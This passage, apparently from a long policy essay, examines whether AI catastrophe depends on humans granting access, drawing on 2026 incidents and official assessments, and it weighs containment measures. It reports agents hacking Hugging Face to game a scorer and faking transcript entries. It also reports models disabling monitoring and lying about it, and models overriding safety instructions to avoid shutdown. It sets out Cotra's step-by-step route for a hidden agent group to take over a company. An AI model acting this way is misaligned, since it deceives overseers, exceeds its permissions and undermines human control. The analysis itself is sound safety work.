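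These readings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's models found flaws that its security staff had missed, and the staff also missed several chances to stop the models. The agents would probably not have got into Hugging Face if the staff had caught the flaws or used those chances. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Pointing out OpenAI's carelessness is denial only if one treats it as the whole explanation.

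### Whether incompetence is reassuring

A defender of the access premise can say that all these cases began with human error, so the premise still holds and the remedy is for people to be more careful. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. OpenAI found in a later test that its model was over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. An expert quoted by Scimex says that changing a system's tools, access or safeguards may make it behave very differently. This supports the view that access matters a great deal and that people control much of it.

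Premise 4 requires people to be able to withhold access in practice, and incompetence is evidence that they often can't. The organisations that failed here are among the most experienced in the world, and they were specifically testing how well a model could hack. Even if their mistakes were unusually stupid, a small firm that connects an agent to its accounts will do no better, because it has no security team and isn't expecting an attack from its own software.

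Carelessness also can't explain why the same mistakes now have worse results, because companies misconfigured computers long before 2026. Baum judged that models up to 2024 could help human hackers but could not hack alone, so a model of that period with an accidental internet connection would probably have achieved nothing. An open connection became dangerous once models could use it to hack on their own, and the degree of danger still depends on the model. Google's model stopped when it identified its targets as real, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried on.

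An AI system that breaks in through an unknown software flaw has not been given access in any useful sense. If writing and installing the flawed software counts as giving access, then every computer break-in involves access that humans gave. No evidence could then count against the premise that humans always give the access, and the premise would not help anyone decide whether a system is dangerous.

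None of these incidents refutes the strong version of the premise outright, because none came close to a catastrophe or affected any machinery. But they do make the premise less reassuring. A government that relied on a register of deliberately granted access would have found an entry for an agent that could install software at OpenAI, but none for access to 41 servers at Hugging Face.

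## Whether a system with access could and would cause a catastrophe

A model with access to a command line, the internet and a payment card may still be harmless, either because it lacks the skill to do much damage or because its goals don't require any.

The skill an AI would need to cause a catastrophe depends on which systems it can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "criticality" for the importance of the systems an AI deals with, such as an energy grid or a financial network. A model connected to a nuclear launch system would need almost no skill, because one bad answer could be enough. A model with only a command line would have to find a critical system, break into it, learn how it works and do the damage before anyone stopped it. No state is known to have given a model control of a nuclear launch, but companies give coding agents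 a command line every day. For the models of late 2026, the practical question is therefore what an agent could and would do from an ordinary computer.

### How the official assessments moved

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at high enough levels to do so. They listed seven such abilities: acting autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, recognising tests, evading monitoring, persuading people, and copying themselves to other machines. Models had shown simple versions of several of these in laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it.

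A real loss of control would require combining many of these abilities over a long period outside the laboratory. The agents of the time could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. They also couldn't reliably pass the identity checks for new customers renting computing power.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was written by METR, the research organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR assessed whether agents working at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to shut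 it down. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

Any of the four companies could have left the exercise without the public finding out. METR also admits it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. If these conditions affected the result, they probably made it more reassuring.

In July, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel warned that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were accumulating. The news outlet Rudaw adds that the panel cited laboratory cases in which AI systems overrode their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The same month, in the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research, Bengio,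 Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) described behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. They added that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check the oversight itself.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September. Its main finding was that Bengio's three conditions for loss of control had been present together in a real system. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel did not predict one, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

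Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. They object that this makes misconduct look like a technical mystery and ignores liability law. Their criticism of the panel's emphasis has some merit, but the panel did call the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Liability gives companies a reason to secure their networks, but engineers would still need a way to train models not to exploit unsecured ones.

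In February, the experts found the necessary abilities mostly in laboratories, but by September they had found all three conditions in a working system. None of them concluded that existing systems could cause a severe and lasting loss of control or kill millions of people. The documents also have different purposes, since a research agenda focuses on unsolved problems. They are not independent of one another either, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report, sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus and co-chairs the UN panel, although each document also drew on dozens of other experts.

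The developers also judged the biological danger of their September models, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to be below the most serious level. Those judgments cover help that a person asks for, so they don't show what an agent might do unasked.

### What agents have been trying to do

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool the scorer of a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of them had tasks that nobody could have completed as intended, because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The test's makers had not realised this, and the agents given these tasks could succeed only by cheating.

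That attack was unusual in its size but not in its motive. In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both were present in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

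The 44 cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, where it saw more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them published by Anthropic, which may mean only that Anthropic publishes more than its rivals. Two came anonymously from companies. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

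In none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But in July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face episode contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, but human investigators read the same transcripts.

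Goals like these are reassuring because they are limited. An agent can get a high score without killing anyone, and an agent that wants only to pass a test has no use for power once the test is over. Some evidence also suggests that worse goals are rare. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as four break-ins, and so presumably no attempt at mass killing. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here would be roughly one in 160 million per transcript. This bound holds only if the search would have caught every attempt, and it doesn't cover future models or situations that offer an agent far more opportunity.

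The same goals are worrying because they don't limit how agents can pursue them. To improve their scores, agents collected passwords, took over servers and tampered with records, all of which would also help an agent that wanted to do harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage" if they have a broad enough goal and access to the real world. If the information about the scorer had been on a hospital's network, the agents would have had the same reason to break in there, and a clumsy intrusion could have stopped equipment that patients needed.

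Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. This is fair, since the word suggests rebellion and most of these agents were doing their assigned task by forbidden means. But that also makes these incidents more relevant to misuse, because a model that pursues an assigned goal this persistently might do the same for a terrorist who got past its safeguards.

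Researchers also don't know what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it, which would require access to the models and their training data. Until the cause is known, the modest goals of this year's agents are weak evidence about what next year's agents will pursue.

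### How close the summer came to a takeover

In late August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, published her own account, Platformer reported. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover.

Her figure of more than 50% describes how far agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of a takeover. Earlier cases typically involved one agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on shared projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. That willingness matters because a takeover would require agents to work towards something that outlasts any single run.

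The route she has in mind goes through an AI company:

1. Agents set up a hidden group of copies on the company's own computers.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring that might reveal it.
3. They draw in newer, more capable models and try to shape those models' goals.
4. The company hands more and more work to AI, until the hidden group in effect runs it.
5. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the company's systems, which gives the group a way to seize physical power.

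Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by around the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by then.

There is no scale for measuring what counts as halfway to a takeover, and the remaining half may be much harder. People saw through the July agents soon after they started looking, and the agents left a huge trail of messages. Cotra replies that the agents weren't trying to hide from people and could easily have tried harder. This is plausible, but nobody has seen these agents try to hide from people.

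OpenAI's poor safeguards may also have made the agents look more formidable than they were, since a better-run company might have stopped them at the first message. But Cotra's scenario requires only one careless company, and OpenAI is among the best resourced.

Other organisations that studied the same events described them more mildly. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a warning scale for loss of control that runs from Level 0 to Level 4. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the summer's incidents at Level 2 and cites deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources among its reasons. In its newsletter *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety judged that the damage appeared limited but that the same hacking skills could enable worse attacks.

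Cotra had read far more of the evidence than most of her critics, but that evidence had gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of events and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Cotra's estimate is best treated as a sign that an informed expert is alarmed, and her six-month forecast is more useful than the 50% figure because events can prove it wrong.

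### Whether an AI that needs people would hold back

AI runs in data centres that depend on people to supply electricity, replace broken chips and repair cooling. Sceptics of catastrophe conclude that an AI without capable robots would be foolish to attack humanity. If it persuaded someone to release a deadly virus, some people would probably survive and could switch the machines off. If nobody survived, the machines would fail for lack of maintenance. Other AI systems might also detect the plan and report it. On this view, an AI only slightly more capable than people would either lose such a fight or foresee losing and not start one.

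This is a good argument against extinction in the near future, and it matches RAND's finding that an AI would have to be able to keep running without humans. One reply is that an AI would need to keep only a data centre or two running, perhaps on solar power, while it designed better robots. That may become possible one day, but the AI would also need to replace failed chips, and a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers. Nobody has shown that any current system could run even one data centre for a year without people doing the physical work.

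The argument is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. A disaster that killed five million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, enough people to keep the data centres running. An AI could therefore cause a global catastrophe without endangering its own supplies, although people might still shut it down in response.

Dependence on people also restrains a system only if it plans far ahead and has a reason to keep existing. Few of the goals that agents have shown so far involve both.

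| What the system is trying to do | Known example | Would needing people hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a test | The attack on Hugging Face | Only if it considered what happens after the test |
| Finish a user's task | The agent that threw a stranger off a gym's waitlist | Only if the harm got in the way of the task |
| Carry out an attacker's orders | The espionage campaign that used Claude | No, because the attacker decides what is worth risking |
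| Keep power for itself over the long term | None outside tests and experiments | Probably, until it could do without people |

This argument therefore holds only if the AI is a sensible strategist. It doesn't apply to a system that causes a disaster by mistake, or to one that serves a cult whose members expect to die.

### Power without machinery

An AI that did plan ahead might be able to gain power without fighting. It would need people to maintain its hardware, but they might keep doing so because they didn't know what it was doing or because they profited from it. Dictators can't run power stations themselves, and they too stay in office because other people keep working for them.

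An AI system might cause a catastrophe from outside the company that built it. An escaped copy could earn money from crime, or from ordinary online work at low prices, since it would have no training costs to recover. It could then hire people or offer its services to a hostile state. But AI companies would be selling the same labour with far more computing power, so an escaped copy might earn very little. It would do best in markets the companies avoid, such as fraud.

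Alternatively, the system could stay inside the AI company. An unmonitored group of agents there could use computing time meant for experiments, influence the training of the next model or quietly weaken the company's safety research. It would start with excellent hardware, maintained by the company's staff. Cotra fears this same route. An agent could also sabotage safety work during its approved tasks, without setting up a secret operation, though this would give it less control over the result.

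There is little evidence that current systems can do these things. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number during one of its break-ins. METR's finding about small rogue deployments makes the route inside a company more believable, but a takeover would take months of secrecy, and the agents at OpenAI attracted attention within weeks. But they escaped for several days at a time, and some of the staff who noticed them let the tests continue.

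If an AI quietly gained influence over a company or a government this way, people would have lost control of it, but that would not yet be a catastrophe in the sense of mass death. The AI would still need a reason to kill people, or enough indifference to let them die. Its need for people might well restrain it at that point. But this dependence is a safeguard because people can switch the AI off, and the danger is that they would by then have lost that ability.

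### Multiplying the chances

The argument so far can be put as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(access) × P(attempt, given access) × P(success, given access and attempt)

"Attempt" here includes any course of action that would cause a catastrophe if it worked, whether or not the system intends the deaths. The probabilities below are invented, and each row describes one system over one year.

| Access | Attempt | Success | Result |
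|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 million |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 1,000 |

The first two rows show that if someone who believed access was rare learns that it is common, their estimate of the risk rises 90-fold but stays below one in a million. A sceptic can therefore be wrong about access and still be right that the danger from one system is small, provided attempts are rare and usually fail. Likewise, the fact that AI companies give access freely does not establish a large risk without evidence about the other two columns.

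But the risk depends on what counts as one system. With a million independent systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 1% using the figures in the first row and about 59% using those in the second. Real systems are far from independent, but a million of them still create more opportunities for a catastrophe than one does.

Multiplying average figures can also be badly misleading, because the systems most likely to gain access are often the ones best able to use it. Suppose one of 100 systems is highly capable, with a 90% chance of getting access and a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding if it tries. The other 99 each have a 1% chance of getting access and a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding if they try. Each of the 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an attempt.

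The average chance of access is then about 1.9%, and the average chance of success is about 1 in 9,100. Multiplying these averages by the chance of an attempt gives a risk of about 2 in a billion. Calculating the risk for each system first and then averaging gives about 90 in a billion, 43 times as much. Almost all of the risk comes from the one capable system, which can't be seen from the averages.

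The chances of gaining access and of using it to cause a catastrophe can also rise together from one model to the next. If a new model is ten times as likely as its predecessor to find a way onto the internet, and ten times as likely to succeed in causing a catastrophe once there, the risk rises a hundredfold even if its goals are no worse.

More capable models could be either more or less likely to attempt to cause a catastrophe. They may understand better what their users would object to, and Anthropic's newer models did behave better in its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. But Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. A low estimate of the risk from today's models therefore may not apply to their successors, even if the successors have no more access.

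## Which access to withhold, and whether withholding it works

A hospital or bank that buys an AI system usually can't change the system's abilities or goals, but it can decide what to connect the system to. Stix and colleagues think researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so they focus their policy proposals on where people deploy a system, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do there. Organisations can act on these today.

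Limiting access can reduce two of the probabilities that make up the risk of catastrophe. Dangerous access becomes less likely, and so does success, because an agent that starts with few permissions has more obstacles to overcome.

### What each limit costs

| Limit | Route to harm that it closes or narrows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | An agent breaking into outside computers | No live data, and staff must carry in software and updates |
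| No internet by default | Connections that nobody meant to leave open | Someone must ask for each exception and justify it |
| Only the permissions a task needs | Damage to accounts and records unrelated to the task | Set-up time, and tasks that fail because a permission is missing |
| Human approval for irreversible steps | Mistakes that nobody can undo | Staff time and delay |
| No connection to critical equipment | Direct commands to pumps, power lines or medical devices | The savings from automating that equipment |
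| Vetted customers for the most capable models | Misuse by strangers | Lost sales, and legitimate users who can't get in |

An air gap is the strictest limit on a network connection because it doesn't rely on software being free of flaws. OpenAI's agents could not have used the flaws they found in an internal service to reach the outside if that service had had no outside connection. But most customers can't air-gap a commercial model such as Claude or ChatGPT, because it runs on the developer's servers and they reach it over the internet. An air gap is mainly useful to developers, governments that receive their own copy of a model, and anyone who runs an open-weight one.

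Blocking internet access by default is a weaker measure, but it makes a forgotten setting less dangerous. If someone forgets to allow a connection that a task needs, the task fails and the person who needed the result complains the same day. An agent left online because someone forgot to block it may go unnoticed for months.

When setting a system's permissions, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether it needs a given tool, and then working through every action the tool would make possible, including harmful ones. Listing these actions is hard for a command line but easy for a tool that only looks up how many boxes of gloves are in a storeroom.

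Human approval is practical only if people reserve it for the steps that matter. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions that Anthropic found among its customers, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. If each review takes two minutes, checking those eight takes 16 minutes a day, while checking all 1,000 takes more than 33 hours. A person may also read eight requests, but will probably start clicking "yes" if there are hundreds. This approach depends on identifying the irreversible actions correctly, though, and an action that looks reversible may not be. For instance, an agent can cancel an order for blood, but the hospital will already have lost the hours it spent waiting.

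Vetting customers addresses misuse but does little about a model's own behaviour. The organisations whose tests went wrong in 2026 included leading AI companies and a government institute, which any vetting scheme would have approved. Customers' access also depends on decisions they can't control. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged the model similarly capable. A hospital that depended on one of the suspended models would have needed another way to do the work.

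### What companies restricted after the summer

By late August 2026, OpenAI was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over the files that contain its models. It had also changed its network so that a single break-in should not be enough to give an agent unauthorised access to the internet. Because of these changes, the company paused part of its training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

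Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Under its new rules, hacking tests should have no internet access by default, and the only outside connection should be to the model itself. Testers should verify that there is no internet access before every test. Anthropic follows these rules and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. Some tests can still have internet access if Anthropic and the tester agree.

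The company began tightening its wider security in April, before it knew about any of the break-ins. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams paused most new features.

The August rules were too narrow because they covered only hacking tests. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also misused ordinary websites during other work, including the company's everyday use of it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment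 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

All these restrictions apply to tests, training and research, while customers can still connect released models to the internet. One reason for the difference is that released models run with safeguards that testers often turn off. But a customer's agent may have real passwords and money, which a test agent usually lacks.

Testing offline also has a drawback for safety. Anthropic learned how Claude treats real websites because Claude had access to them. An offline test can use copies, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that a site is a copy, so developers could know less about how their products behave online.

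### The scientists' letter and the case against it

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. The signatories, who include Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, ask for work on both alignment and security, and reject blaming the summer's incidents on badly aligned models alone or careless security alone.

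The letter makes three requests:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should adopt strong containment immediately and "initially default to airgapping" those models.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for alignment and containment that would later allow more access, such as an internet connection.
- Organisations should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

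David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who signed the letter, said its drafters had consulted people in AI and security. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board", so far only an idea, that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports.

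The request for air gaps is reasonable for tests but very demanding for products. The leading models of late 2026 can all hack to some degree, and air-gapping them all would end public chatbots and coding agents as people now use them. The letter does allow some flexibility, because it also discusses models that stay connected to the internet and says that what they may do should depend on how well scientists can predict their behaviour. But the three requests don't specify how good at hacking a model must be before the air gap applies, and a regulator would have to decide that first.

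Nobody seems to have published reasons for declining to sign. The best argument on the other side comes from an earlier letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which more than 100 companies backed in August. It warns that AI-enabled attacks will soon become far more widespread, and argues that defenders have limited time to use AI to fix old weaknesses first. The letter asks governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities "access to capable defensive AI", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also asks AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

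On this view, withholding the best models from a water company leaves its pumps exposed to attackers who use slightly worse models. The companies that make this argument also sell the models, but that doesn't make it wrong. An isolated model can still search a copy of a program for flaws, which is a large part of defence, but it can't respond to an intruder on a live network, where minutes may matter. The two letters therefore conflict more over emergencies, when a defender may need a connected model with broad permissions, than over tests, which can mostly run offline.

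The Center for AI Safety expects that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will take years, and that AI's abilities will advance much faster. If so, sandboxes that depend on complicated software will keep failing. That is a reason to use air gaps where they are practical, and to give connected agents as little as possible to misuse.

### A hospital's supply agent

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to keep its storerooms stocked with gloves, drugs and saline. The agent's supplier requests seven permissions for a standard installation. The example and its figures are invented.

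Stix and colleagues would have the hospital first ask whether the setting is high-stakes and how a failure might spread. An operating theatre can't run without anaesthetics, so the hospital should treat ordering supplies as high-stakes, even though it looks like office work. The hospital can then go through the permissions one by one.

| Permission requested | What could go wrong | Narrower permission that still does the job |
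|---|---|---|
| Read all patient records, to forecast demand | Private data leaks | Read daily totals of each item used, without names |
| Change stock records | A wrong count hides a shortage | Suggest corrections, which a storeroom clerk confirms |
| Order from any supplier and pay from the hospital's account | A fraudulent seller or a misread price drains the account | Order listed items from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 an order and $20,000 a day |
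| Send email from the hospital's address | The agent makes promises or reveals information | Fill in a standard order form, while staff write everything else |
| Browse the web for better prices | A misleading page changes an order, or the agent submits a form it shouldn't | Read price lists that approved suppliers send |
| Control the drug refrigerators | A wrong setting spoils vaccines | Read the temperature but not change it |
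| Install new software and connections | The agent gains access that nobody reviewed | None, because technical staff install what it needs |

The narrower set keeps most of the benefit, since the agent can still forecast demand and place routine orders overnight. The hospital loses some bargains from suppliers it hasn't approved, and its staff have to handle the exceptions. If the agent places 200 orders a day and 5% of them exceed a limit, a manager has to review ten orders, which takes half an hour at three minutes each.

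In return, the possible loss is much smaller. If the agent went wrong on a Friday night and nobody looked until Monday morning, it could waste at most $20,000 a day, whereas with an open login to an account holding $5 million it could waste the full amount.

Spending limits don't stop an agent from ordering too little. The hospital could set a minimum stock level for each essential item in its ordinary stock software, so that it alerts staff to a shortage even if the agent is wrong. Staff also need to be able to place orders themselves, because after a train crash the hospital may have to buy more in an hour than the agent is allowed to spend in a day.

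A single hospital also can't see the danger that arises when many hospitals' agents act alike. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same agent, each uses 1,000 bags of saline a week, and manufacturers make just enough for all of them. If a false report of a shortage leads every agent to order two extra weeks' supply, the hospitals together ask for a million bags that don't exist. At $2 a bag, each extra order costs $4,000, so every agent stays within its limits, but the hospitals whose orders are filled last run out. Stix and colleagues recommend checking before deployment for this kind of failure, which spreads between connected systems. The distributor can prevent it more easily than any hospital can, because it sees all the orders and can ration the supply.

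### People, downloaded models and other organisations

Limits on networks and tools do not stop a person from acting on a model's output. In the ship case, an air gap around the chatbot would have made no difference if the analyst had still copied its false answer into a report. A scientist who wants help with a pathogen only needs to be able to read the model's answers. The useful limits on this kind of harm are on who may use the most capable models and which questions those models answer, along with checks by the suppliers of materials.

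People can also remove limits on an agent's access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. A hospital could reduce this danger by not letting the person who works with the agent expand its permissions. The agent would then have to persuade someone who hasn't been relying on its help.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap, because no developer can limit what people connect a downloaded copy to, or take the copy back. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its own agents showed in July. Restrictions on the leading models therefore delay a deliberate attacker by only months. The delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix old weaknesses.

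Governments could try to restrict the release of capable open-weight models, but that has drawbacks. An open letter defending these models, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It adds that open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. Fortune's account of the suspended Claude models supports the worry about relying on one supplier. The letter gives good reasons to want some open models, but weaker reasons to release one that can already break into well-defended companies. Attackers can use such a model at once, and safeguards developed later don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

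Each restriction also has to hold at every organisation that runs a capable model. The break-ins listed in BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026) involved four companies' models, so good practice at any one company would not have prevented them all. An organisation may not know which of its agents are online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched the tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and missed a set of tests that were also connected.

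Several layers of protection help a great deal, provided they don't fail together. Suppose 100 organisations each rely on one barrier with a 1% chance of failing in a year. The chance that at least one barrier fails is about 63%. If each organisation adds a second, independent barrier of the same quality, the chance that both fail at one or more organisations is about 1%. But if one contractor sets up both barriers from the same faulty instructions, the second adds almost no protection.

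Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' access until some systems have, or could get, enough to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and think society will probably reach it unless it manages these pressures carefully. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probability or date. Still, it gives organisations a reason to review their agents' permissions regularly, since each small extension may look harmless by itself.

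The owners of dangerous equipment can withhold access to it without any AI company's help. A water utility, for example, can take its pump controllers off the public internet, change the default passwords and keep a manual override. These steps make an attack harder whether the attacker uses Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all. The drawback is that an engineer may have to drive to a pumping station at night instead of logging in from home.
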